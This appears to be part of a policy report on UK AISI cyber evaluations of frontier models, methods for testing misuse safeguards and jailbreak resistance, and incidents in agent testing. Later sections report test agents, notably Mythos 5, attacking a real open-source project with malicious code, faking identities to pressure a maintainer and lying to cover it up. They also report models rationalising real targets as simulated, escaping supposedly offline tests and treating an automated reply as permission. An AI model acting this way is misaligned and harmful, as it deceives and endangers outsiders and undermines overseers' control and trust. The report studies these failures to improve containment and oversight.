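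Both Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test these hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This is evidence of broader problem-solving ability, because without a planted route the models could not succeed just by recognising a familiar exercise.

### Which way each caveat points

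The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, but the results overstate what attackers could do to a real company in some ways and understate it in others.

| Condition of the test | Likely bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AISI had the cyber safeguards disabled | Too high for users of the public versions | Safeguards may block or expose an attack |
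| No security team watched the network | Too high | A team might notice the intruder and shut it out |
| A router error exposed internal systems | Too high for attacks from outside | The models skipped part of the break-in |
| Some Windows protections were off, and security updates dated from before September 2026 | Too high for well-kept networks | The models faced fewer obstacles |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, ordinary users or old systems | Unclear | It had fewer places to search, but also fewer of the weaknesses that attackers usually exploit |
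| The models had no internet access or human help | Too low | A real attacker could look things up and correct mistakes |

Disabling the safeguards doesn't weaken the result as a measure of ability, but the result doesn't show that a customer could repeat the attack with the public product.

The lack of a security team matters more, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, and a company that monitors its network around the clock would have many chances to notice an attack in that time. Automatic protection was running, but nobody investigated its alerts. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the models could stay hidden or work faster than defenders.

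The router error is the most awkward caveat, because AISI designed the range to test whether a model could get past strong outer defences. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise", meaning already inside the network but without a password. The Last Ones also begins inside the network, so Zero Energy remains a harder test of what happens after entry. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same error and still failed, which suggests the error did not make the range easy.

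AISI's review did not catch the error, and a test with an unknown flaw measures something different from what its designers intended. In one sense the error made the range more realistic, because real networks also contain mistakes that their owners have missed. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

The lack of cloud services limits the result in a different way. Most organisations now use a cloud provider to manage their logins, but Zero Energy does not. A success on Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about networks that do, whether one expects them to be easier or harder to attack.

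Another evaluator, Irregular, got less dramatic results with one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Irregular's results still support AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was a large improvement, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

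A further weakness is that SpecterOps also works for OpenAI. SpecterOps says in *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) that it helped to build The Last Ones and does adversarial testing and skills training with OpenAI. There is no sign that OpenAI learned anything about Zero Energy in advance, and the range had no planted route that could have leaked. But results on it have so far been reported only for OpenAI's models, and AISI's planned tests of other companies' models would help to rule out an unfair advantage.

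### What follows for real networks

The April 2026 results support the claim that the best models could take over a small, poorly protected network once inside it. The December results extend this claim to a better protected network in which nobody had planted a way through. A few successful runs are enough to establish both claims, because they are about what is possible.

To estimate how many British companies are vulnerable, AISI would have to run the models on many networks like theirs, including some with security teams that respond to attacks.

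Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. This judgement rests on the test and on the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many companies protect themselves. It is plausible because Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks.

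Haigh expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027, based on a lag of 4 to 6 months. AISI's published range is 4 to 7 months, which would put an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. That assumes open models catch up after a large jump as quickly as they did after smaller ones, which AISI has not yet observed.

AISI's statement that there is "currently no evidence" that progress will slow should also be read with caution, because AISI no longer has a published measure precise enough to detect a modest slowdown. By spring 2026 the best models had reached the limit of its narrow suite, and The Last Ones and Zero Energy differ too much to calculate a rate of progress from one to the other. The results do show that ability rose quickly between April and December.

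Attacks outside the laboratory also can't be used to check AISI's findings about models that attack alone. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, which show that attackers already use AI against real and presumably defended systems. But people took part in those attacks, and the models' share of the work is unknown.

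## Testing whether safeguards against misuse hold

AISI had switched off safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and whether an ordinary customer could repeat the attacks depends on those safeguards. AISI tests safeguards separately by having its staff attack them.

### The layers of protection

Companies put several safeguards around a model because each one has weaknesses. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the set they would expect a leading company to use.

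Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It works poorly when harmless and harmful questions look alike, as they do on DualChem.

An input filter blocks a harmful request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Both log what they block.

Those records let the developer monitor accounts. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, and bans the account if the user continues after a warning. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. The developer also checks customers' identities, because a ban does little if the user can quickly open a new account.

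The Irish Times's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run limited-access programmes, which reserve the most dangerous abilities for people the developer has vetted. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the newspaper that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make a vaccine. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would therefore stop many medical researchers too. Vetting lets the developer judge the person as well as the question. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access for specialised biology tools, based on how risky the tool is and whether the user has a legitimate reason to use it.

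Several layers of safeguards are better than one, but they add less protection when they miss the same requests. If refusal training and a filter each let through 10% of harmful requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would let through 1%. But a request that gets past the refusal training may well get past the filter too, and the combined figure would then be closer to 10%.

### Who the attacker is

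A statement that a model's safeguards held means little unless the tester specifies the attacker. A filter that stops a casual user may barely delay a state laboratory. The tester has to state the attacker's skill, time and money, and the people who play the attacker need at least as much of each.

Clymer and colleagues choose a novice attacker with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards that pass a test against this attacker may still fail against a trained virologist or a well-funded group.

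Assumptions about what an attacker can do also go out of date. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools. An evaluator who assumed in 2024 that a novice could not write such software would now have to reconsider, even if the safeguards had not changed.

### AISI's five steps

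In February 2025 AISI published advice for developers on testing their own safeguards, along with a template of questions to answer. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. If its usage policy forbids customers to use the model for malicious cyber attacks, for example, AISI wants the developer to require the safeguards to prevent such use, and to specify which attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, because some attacker will always get through. The developer can make it testable by adding a limit, such as the number of harmful answers a novice may obtain in a month of trying.

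The second step is to describe the safeguards. AISI distinguishes those that stop a user from getting harmful answers, those that keep dangerous users out, and those that keep the other two working, such as a process for fixing newly found weaknesses. The description leaves out protection against theft of the model.

The developer then gathers evidence. A red team can attack all the safeguards together or one at a time, and the developer can run a fixed set of harmful requests to see how many the model answers. A fixed set is easy to run and repeat after each update, but an attacker whose first request fails will try another, so safeguards can score well on the set and still be easy to bypass. AISI also wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence or check the developer's own.

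The fourth step is a plan for tests after release. Far more people attack a public model than a red team can imitate, and they share what they find, so a result from launch day may be wrong a month later.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why. AISI recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version with the sensitive parts removed.

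The weak point is that the developer writes the requirement, chooses the evidence and judges the result. A developer could follow all five steps and still set a requirement it knew it could meet. Outside review reduces this risk, but the principles are voluntary.

### How long AISI needed

The most direct evidence of how well safeguards work is how long AISI's experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole class of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives several comparisons of these times, without naming the models.

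| What AISI compared | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes (the older model) | Over 7 hours (the newer model) |
| Two developers' recent models, biological requests | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
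| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

The often-quoted fortyfold improvement comes from the first row. On the older model, the expert used a weakness that was already public, and the model complied with 98% of the harmful requests. For the newer model, the expert needed a new and complex attack, which worked on 89%. Its developer had made misuse harder but had not prevented it.

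AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The other rows show that the improvement was uneven. Developers concentrate their defences on biological weapons, and some put far more work into them than others. Biology may also be easier to defend than hacking, because fewer people have a harmless reason to ask the most dangerous questions. AISI found that even within one category, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

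More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI compared how well models scored on a science benchmark with how well they withstood human attackers in a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into their defences. A government can therefore reasonably ask a company with weak safeguards to match a competitor's without waiting for a more capable model.

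These tests cover models released up to October 2025, and AISI had not published a second edition by late November 2026. The times are therefore a poor guide to the safeguards on the models that solved Zero Energy.

### From hours of work to an estimate of risk

A safeguard that takes seven hours to get past is more likely to deter someone who is merely curious than someone planning a murder. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, introduces Clymer and colleagues' method for taking this difference into account. The method combines the work needed to get past a safeguard with how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

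Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model, of whom 60% would persist for ten minutes and 5% for seven hours. Increasing the time it takes to beat the safeguard from ten minutes to seven hours would cut the number who succeed from 600 to 50, a reduction of 92%.

That reduction lasts only while the attackers work separately. If one of the 50 posts a universal jailbreak that anybody can copy in a few minutes, at least 600 people get past the safeguard again, until the developer finds out and repairs it.

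Harm may also fall by a smaller percentage than the number of people who get through, because the most persistent people may be the most dangerous. Suppose each of the 50 has a 2% chance of going on to cause serious harm, and each of the other 550 has a 0.1% chance. With the easy safeguard, there would be an average of 1.55 harmful events a year, compared with 1.0 with the hard one. The hard safeguard would therefore reduce the number of people who get through by 92%, but the harm by only 35%.

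Clymer and colleagues build a fuller version of this calculation. Specialists write a set of requests that cover the steps toward a particular harm, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The results form a curve for each red-team member, showing how many requests they got answered after a given amount of work.

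The developer tests account bans separately, because repeated bans would leave the red team little time to attack the other layers. Testers carry on after actions that would have got them banned, and the developer adds the time they would have needed to get a new account, which a second team measures.

The developer then estimates the annual risk:

R = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers keep going. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the model and its safeguards, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

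In the calculation, safeguards count as a delay. Suppose a novice needs answers to 200 questions and can use ten a day, so the work would take 20 days with an unprotected model. If safeguards add half an hour to each question, the delay is 100 hours, or 12.5 eight-hour working days, and the total rises to 32.5 days. But a universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and then works for all 200 questions adds less than one day.

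The fortyfold improvement in AISI's first comparison would by itself make little difference against an attacker who already intends to spend weeks. It matters much more whether the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak, forcing the attacker to start again. Monitoring and quick repairs may therefore help more than making the initial barrier take hours longer to break, at least for harms that take a long time to prepare.

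Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers still need time for everything else they must do. A developer who promises to respond within one month would therefore act in time. This reasoning fails for any harm that an attacker can cause in a few days with a few answers, and they leave this case unsolved.

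### The safety case

The estimate is one part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British defence procurement uses the same idea. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the simpler kind, the developer uses capability evaluations to argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. If the model has that ability, the developer needs the second kind, which is an argument that the safeguards keep the risk down.

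In Clymer and colleagues' example, the second argument depends on many claims all being true. The test requests must resemble what attackers would ask. The red team must be more skilled than the attackers, be well paid for success, and have no financial interest in the release, such as shares in the company. The developer must keep testing after launch and fix problems within a month.

Setting the claims out like this lets a critic see exactly which one to dispute and how much of the argument rests on judgement. Clymer and colleagues cite "expert assessment" as the evidence that the requests are representative and that the risk model's assumptions and numbers are cautious. They describe the risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so an estimate such as "0.3 expected deaths a year" would be far less certain than it sounds. A developer could still use the model to find which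 assumption changes the estimate most, and study that one first.

If every estimate errs on the side of caution, the final risk figure may be high enough to block a harmless product, and companies will learn to ignore it.

### What expert hours leave out

All these calculations are based on the time a red team needed, which partly depends on luck. If seven hours is the average and a search is equally likely to succeed in any minute, someone has about a 2.4% chance of getting through in the first ten minutes. In the example with 1,000 would-be misusers, 600 try for at least that long, so about 14 of them would succeed within ten minutes, and any of them could share the method.

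Luck also affects comparisons between models. If each measured time came from a single search of this kind, the times for two equally strong safeguards would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. The public weakness in the older model is a good reason to believe that the observed difference was real, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

The measured time reflects both the quality of the safeguard and what attackers already know at the time of the test. An expert who breaks a safeguard in seven hours draws on years of practice and on what they learned from breaking earlier models. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Once somebody publishes a method, though, a novice needs almost no skill, as the ten-minute result suggests.

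In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so money may become a more useful measure than human hours. A report that gave the hours, the money and the number of accounts the testers would have lost would be easier to compare with a real attacker's budget.

The times also measure only whether the model complied. AISI acknowledges that its compliance rate doesn't show whether an answer was correct or whether a novice could have used it. The null result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows how wide the gap between compliance and usable help can be.

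### Whether a test can show anything but failure

Critics can point out that this kind of testing never proves a safeguard secure. A red team that finds nothing in 100 hours might have found something in the next hour. And since AISI has broken every system it tested, every one of them would have failed a simple pass-or-fail test.

Measuring how long an attack takes answers the second complaint, because a safeguard that falls in ten minutes is plainly worse than one that takes seven hours to break. The first complaint is harder to answer. An attack that took seven hours shows that the fastest one takes *at most* that long for people with similar skills, but a safety case needs a guarantee that attackers will take *at least* a certain time. Clymer and colleagues try to meet this requirement by making the red team better than the attackers. That is reasonable when the attacker is a lone novice,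 but much less so when many attackers share their discoveries.

If testers break a safeguard quickly, that is nearly conclusive evidence that it is weak. A developer whose safeguard lasts ten minutes should assume that anyone who wants the model's dangerous knowledge can get it. When a safeguard takes a long time to break, that is weaker evidence of its strength, and it supports a release only alongside monitoring, repairs and some reason to think that few attackers remain.

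Even an imperfect safeguard can delay attackers. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can easily use it. A government can use that period to repair its computer systems or prepare for an outbreak. To plan for this, officials need a rough idea of how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. They can estimate this from how long red teams take to do so, although these times don't prove that the safeguards are secure.

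### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

Testers who find a jailbreak have to report it to the developer without revealing it to attackers. Software companies have long had an arrangement in which anyone who finds a flaw reports it privately and waits for a repair before publishing. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. One version is a bounty programme, which pays members of the public who report a way past the safeguards.

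Fixing a jailbreak is less certain than fixing a bug in ordinary software. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty line of code, but a jailbreak exploits something a model or filter learned in training, so similar wordings may still work after one is blocked. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving variations of a known jailbreak to several testers to see whether the fix works. In their example, the developer also adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data and updates its model and filters every 24 hours.

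AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards under voluntary arrangements, reports the weaknesses and helps to fix them. The Trends Report links the longer break-in times to faster repair of universal jailbreaks and to additional layers of safeguards, including OpenAI's method of training models to reason about safety rules and Anthropic's filters. It doesn't separate the effects of these measures, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement depended on AISI's reports. In May 2026 AISI announced that it would also work with Microsoft on testing safeguards.

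### Open-weight models

Most of this protection disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights. Nobody can ban the users, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Steph Guerra, whose team at RAND tested several open-weight models, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

A developer can still try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the data it learns from. In a post on managing the risks of open-weight models, AISI calls this one of the two most important techniques. The other is auditing the model before release, with testers who have full access to it measuring the danger.

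Early results from filtering language models' training data were encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology from the data. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, while trained refusals can disappear after a few hundred steps.

In October 2026, researchers from AISI, SecureBio, Oxford and elsewhere tried the same approach on models that predict the properties of proteins (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on filtered data. The narrowest filter removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins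 and their close relatives.

The filter selectively limited the models' ability with viral proteins, as intended, and its effect was stronger in larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein and were scored on how well the ranking matched laboratory results (1 would be a perfect match). From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 when the researchers had removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

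But the results behind the averages varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in a test of predicting missing parts of viral proteins. For some other virus families, the filter made almost no difference to the mutation scores.

The filter was also cheap to undo. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this took only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would also cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable data. At that price, even ten thousand steps of training are a weak defence against anybody with the necessary skills.

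The cost of undoing the filter rose with the size of the model, so filtering might protect much larger models better. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, it would be roughly $5,000 to $8,000 for a model 100 times larger. That is well within the $30,000 budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, although a novice might not know how to do the training.

The filter may work better or worse than this result suggests. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and tested a single type of model that is relatively poor at viral proteins to begin with. Longer training would probably have made the filter's effect larger. But they tried only one way of restoring the ability, and others that need fewer resources may exist. They measured how well the models predict, and nobody yet has a good way to convert those scores into a risk of harm.

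Few specialised biology models have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds safeguards in 95% of notable frontier language models but in 1.4% of other notable biological models.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, a mid-sized model became worse mainly at those families, so it had not learned much about them from the others. Someone without the data would therefore struggle to restore the lost ability. It is too late to restrict data on most known viruses, because their sequences are already public, but restrictions could work for new data that laboratories have not yet released.

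Guerra proposes adding obstacles at the later stages of an attack as well. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and health authorities can watch for early signs of misuse and prepare a rapid response. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, but they take time to build. Good safeguards on closed models may not provide much of that time, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

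## Preventing harm from the tests themselves

To find out what a model can do without its safeguards, testers have to run it without them. This was a small risk when models only answered questions. But an agent can run code and send messages, so a badly contained test can affect people who have nothing to do with it, as happened at AISI in July 2026.

### Why the tests became hazardous

AISI added cyber ranges to its short hacking tasks partly to make its tests more realistic. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, notes that public hacking puzzles poorly represented the monitoring a real defender would have. The agents work inside a sandbox, but models become harder to test safely as they become more capable, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025).

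In some range tests, AISI gave agents a live internet connection, because a human attacker would have one and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. AISI had accepted this combination of risks with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

The risk of harm grows with the number of test runs. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of independent runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 122 runs is about 71% (1 − 0.99¹²²). A few trial runs would probably not reveal this behavior.

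### AISI's incident

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are poor evidence of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack.

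That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. It proposed a change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where developers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. According to The Record, the agent posted endorsements from fake accounts and sent emails under false names.

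Another GitHub user then publicly identified the malware. The agent removed evidence, claimed to have included the code by accident and arranged more fake endorsements. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent replaced the malicious code with a new version while claiming to have fixed a mistake. The maintainer rejected the change.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI also disabled internal access to its most capable models. The response was quick, but nobody had been watching the test itself as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring, up to three days after the unsanctioned activity began.

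AISI published an account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. By then it had reviewed all the runs, told GitHub and contacted others who were affected. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions commentators who suspected the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' products. That is unlikely, because GitHub confirmed that the agent broke its terms of service, and AISI's account of its own mistakes reflected poorly on it.

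AISI had provided the internet connection, so no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. That prompt doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in runs with the correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people online, because it had assumed that their training made that instruction unnecessary.

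AISI promised to tighten controls on internet access, require staff to justify that access for each test, and add live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. It also promised to check that every task has a permitted solution. All its evaluations except the range tests already had detailed network controls. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By then it had tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations without an internet connection.

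### Incidents at the companies

The developers had similar incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. In four incidents, Claude models entered outside systems during tests that Anthropic believed were offline. In one, 15 systems installed a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published. Meta disclosed incidents involving its coding model, and Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by Gemini. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a security company executive, counts roughly 30 accounts from the four companies between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. In the best-documented cases, the agents were still pursuing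 their assigned task, and the tester's controls failed to contain them.

### Why Mythos 5 went on

Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) later withdrew that reading. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

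AISI reached a similar conclusion about its incident in October. The Indian Express (2026) reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. It also wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated but never that simulated targets were real, whereas a model that was merely confused should sometimes make the second mistake too.

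AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and found similar behaviour in other models, including GPT-6 Astra. But the evidence comes only from cyber tests, and the models may have behaved differently because they suspected they were in a simulation. AISI also cautions that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions.

Anthropic responded that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. Both statements can be true if they refer to different monitors. In tests on Anthropic's own incidents, monitors that block actions as they happen worked reliably, while those that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. Monitors should therefore check an agent's actions against outside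 evidence instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

Better training may reduce the problem. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still far too high for testers to rely on the model to avoid harm.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

AISI also turned its July incident into a test. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a sandbox without internet access. The model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task, and AISI observed whether it would attack simulated outsiders. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

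GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In a second version of the test, AISI instructed the model to stay within a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

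GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. This was partly a flaw in the test, because a real supervisor could have said no. But the flaw is realistic, since companies leave agents to work unattended.

OpenAI reports that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI's covers many situations together, while AISI chose one in which a model had already misbehaved. AISI's percentages also count only completed attacks, so if two models started attacks equally often, the more capable one would still have a higher percentage.

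### Ten practices for test incidents

On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They were NIST, through its centre CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance concerns "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody asked for and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the operator's means of oversight. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

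The checklist below draws on summaries by The National Law Review (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Stage | Practices | What testers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Set technical controls<br>2. Get staff and the organisation ready | Agents can reach only the systems and sites they need, through a monitored gateway. Staff have practised stopping them. Outside auditors have assessed the controls, and senior leaders have accepted the remaining risk. |
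| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors | Each agent has a defined boundary. Monitors cover the model, its scaffold, the machine and the network, and agents cannot alter them or their logs. Decoys reveal agents that have left their boundary. |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence<br>6. Stop the activity | Affected runs stop automatically and similar agents pause. Staff cancel any login details the agent obtained and keep the logs, model weights and test environment. People verify the main facts. |
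| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Staff rebuild from clean copies and test every control. They replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. After a training incident, they avoid reinforcing the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it. |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Inform the public | Everyone whose systems the agent compromised hears about it, even if they were not the final target. The tester meets its legal duties, shares near-misses as well as incidents, and publishes details as early as feasible. |

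By this standard, AISI did badly at preparation and detection in July but well at response and reporting. AISI had not forbidden the agents to deceive people, but its incident still fits the definition because the definition includes implicit limits. The later agents that followed the first one's messages are harder to classify. Under the guidance, an action counts as instructed if it came from "any adversarial source", but it is unclear whether that includes another misbehaving agent.

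An executive of a security vendor objects in TechRadar that the guidance is written for testers and does little for their victims. It does tell testers to notify victims, but it asks them to tell the public only "as early as feasible", which leaves a lot of room for delay. By his account, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. He has a commercial interest, but these delays show why a deadline would help.

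Governments have started to go further. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), Donald Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that three days later Narayan, the British AI minister, said his government would develop its own procedures for incidents involving agents, including how to support the people affected. NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on computer incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports warnings from a NIST workshop that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a good reason to make shutdown automatic.

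### Realism against containment

An agent tested without internet access can't look up current documentation or download a tool the tester didn't expect it to need, though a real attacker could do both. If it fails, it may have lacked only something it could have found quickly online, so the failure is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Mathur quotes AISI as saying that it ran all its Zero Energy tests "with the internet off", and both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still took over the network. Internet access might have made the models' attacks faster or cheaper, but AISI did not need it to show that the attacks could succeed.

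Those tests also show the value of keeping the range offline. The router error that AISI had missed made the result harder to interpret, but it harmed nobody because the range was offline. Under the US guidance, testers should expect agents to find such errors often, so a test should stay safe when one of its barriers fails.

Testers can recover some of the lost realism by copying software and documentation into the sandbox, but the copies must be read-only. Live access to a site like GitHub gives an agent useful tools but also lets it contact real developers. AISI had provided internet access so that agents could download tools, and copies could have served much of that purpose. However, testers have to guess what an agent will need, and if they guess wrong, they will underestimate the model's abilities.

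Copied files can't reproduce how people respond to deception. In July, the real maintainer rejected the malicious code, whereas simulated reviewers approved GPT-6 Astra's code in the attacks it completed. The cases involve different models, but the difference is a reason not to treat 29.2% as the rate at which GPT-6 Astra would fool real maintainers. Testers could get better evidence by recruiting people who agree to act as maintainers. The bystanders on GitHub had not agreed to take part, and a more realistic score does not justify experimenting on them.

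A model's belief that its actions are real is the hardest thing to reproduce offline. In an obvious simulation, a model may behave better because it expects its testers to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's repeat of its incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, which suggests that the second possibility matters. The 30% rate may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet, but giving the models real targets to find out would be reckless.

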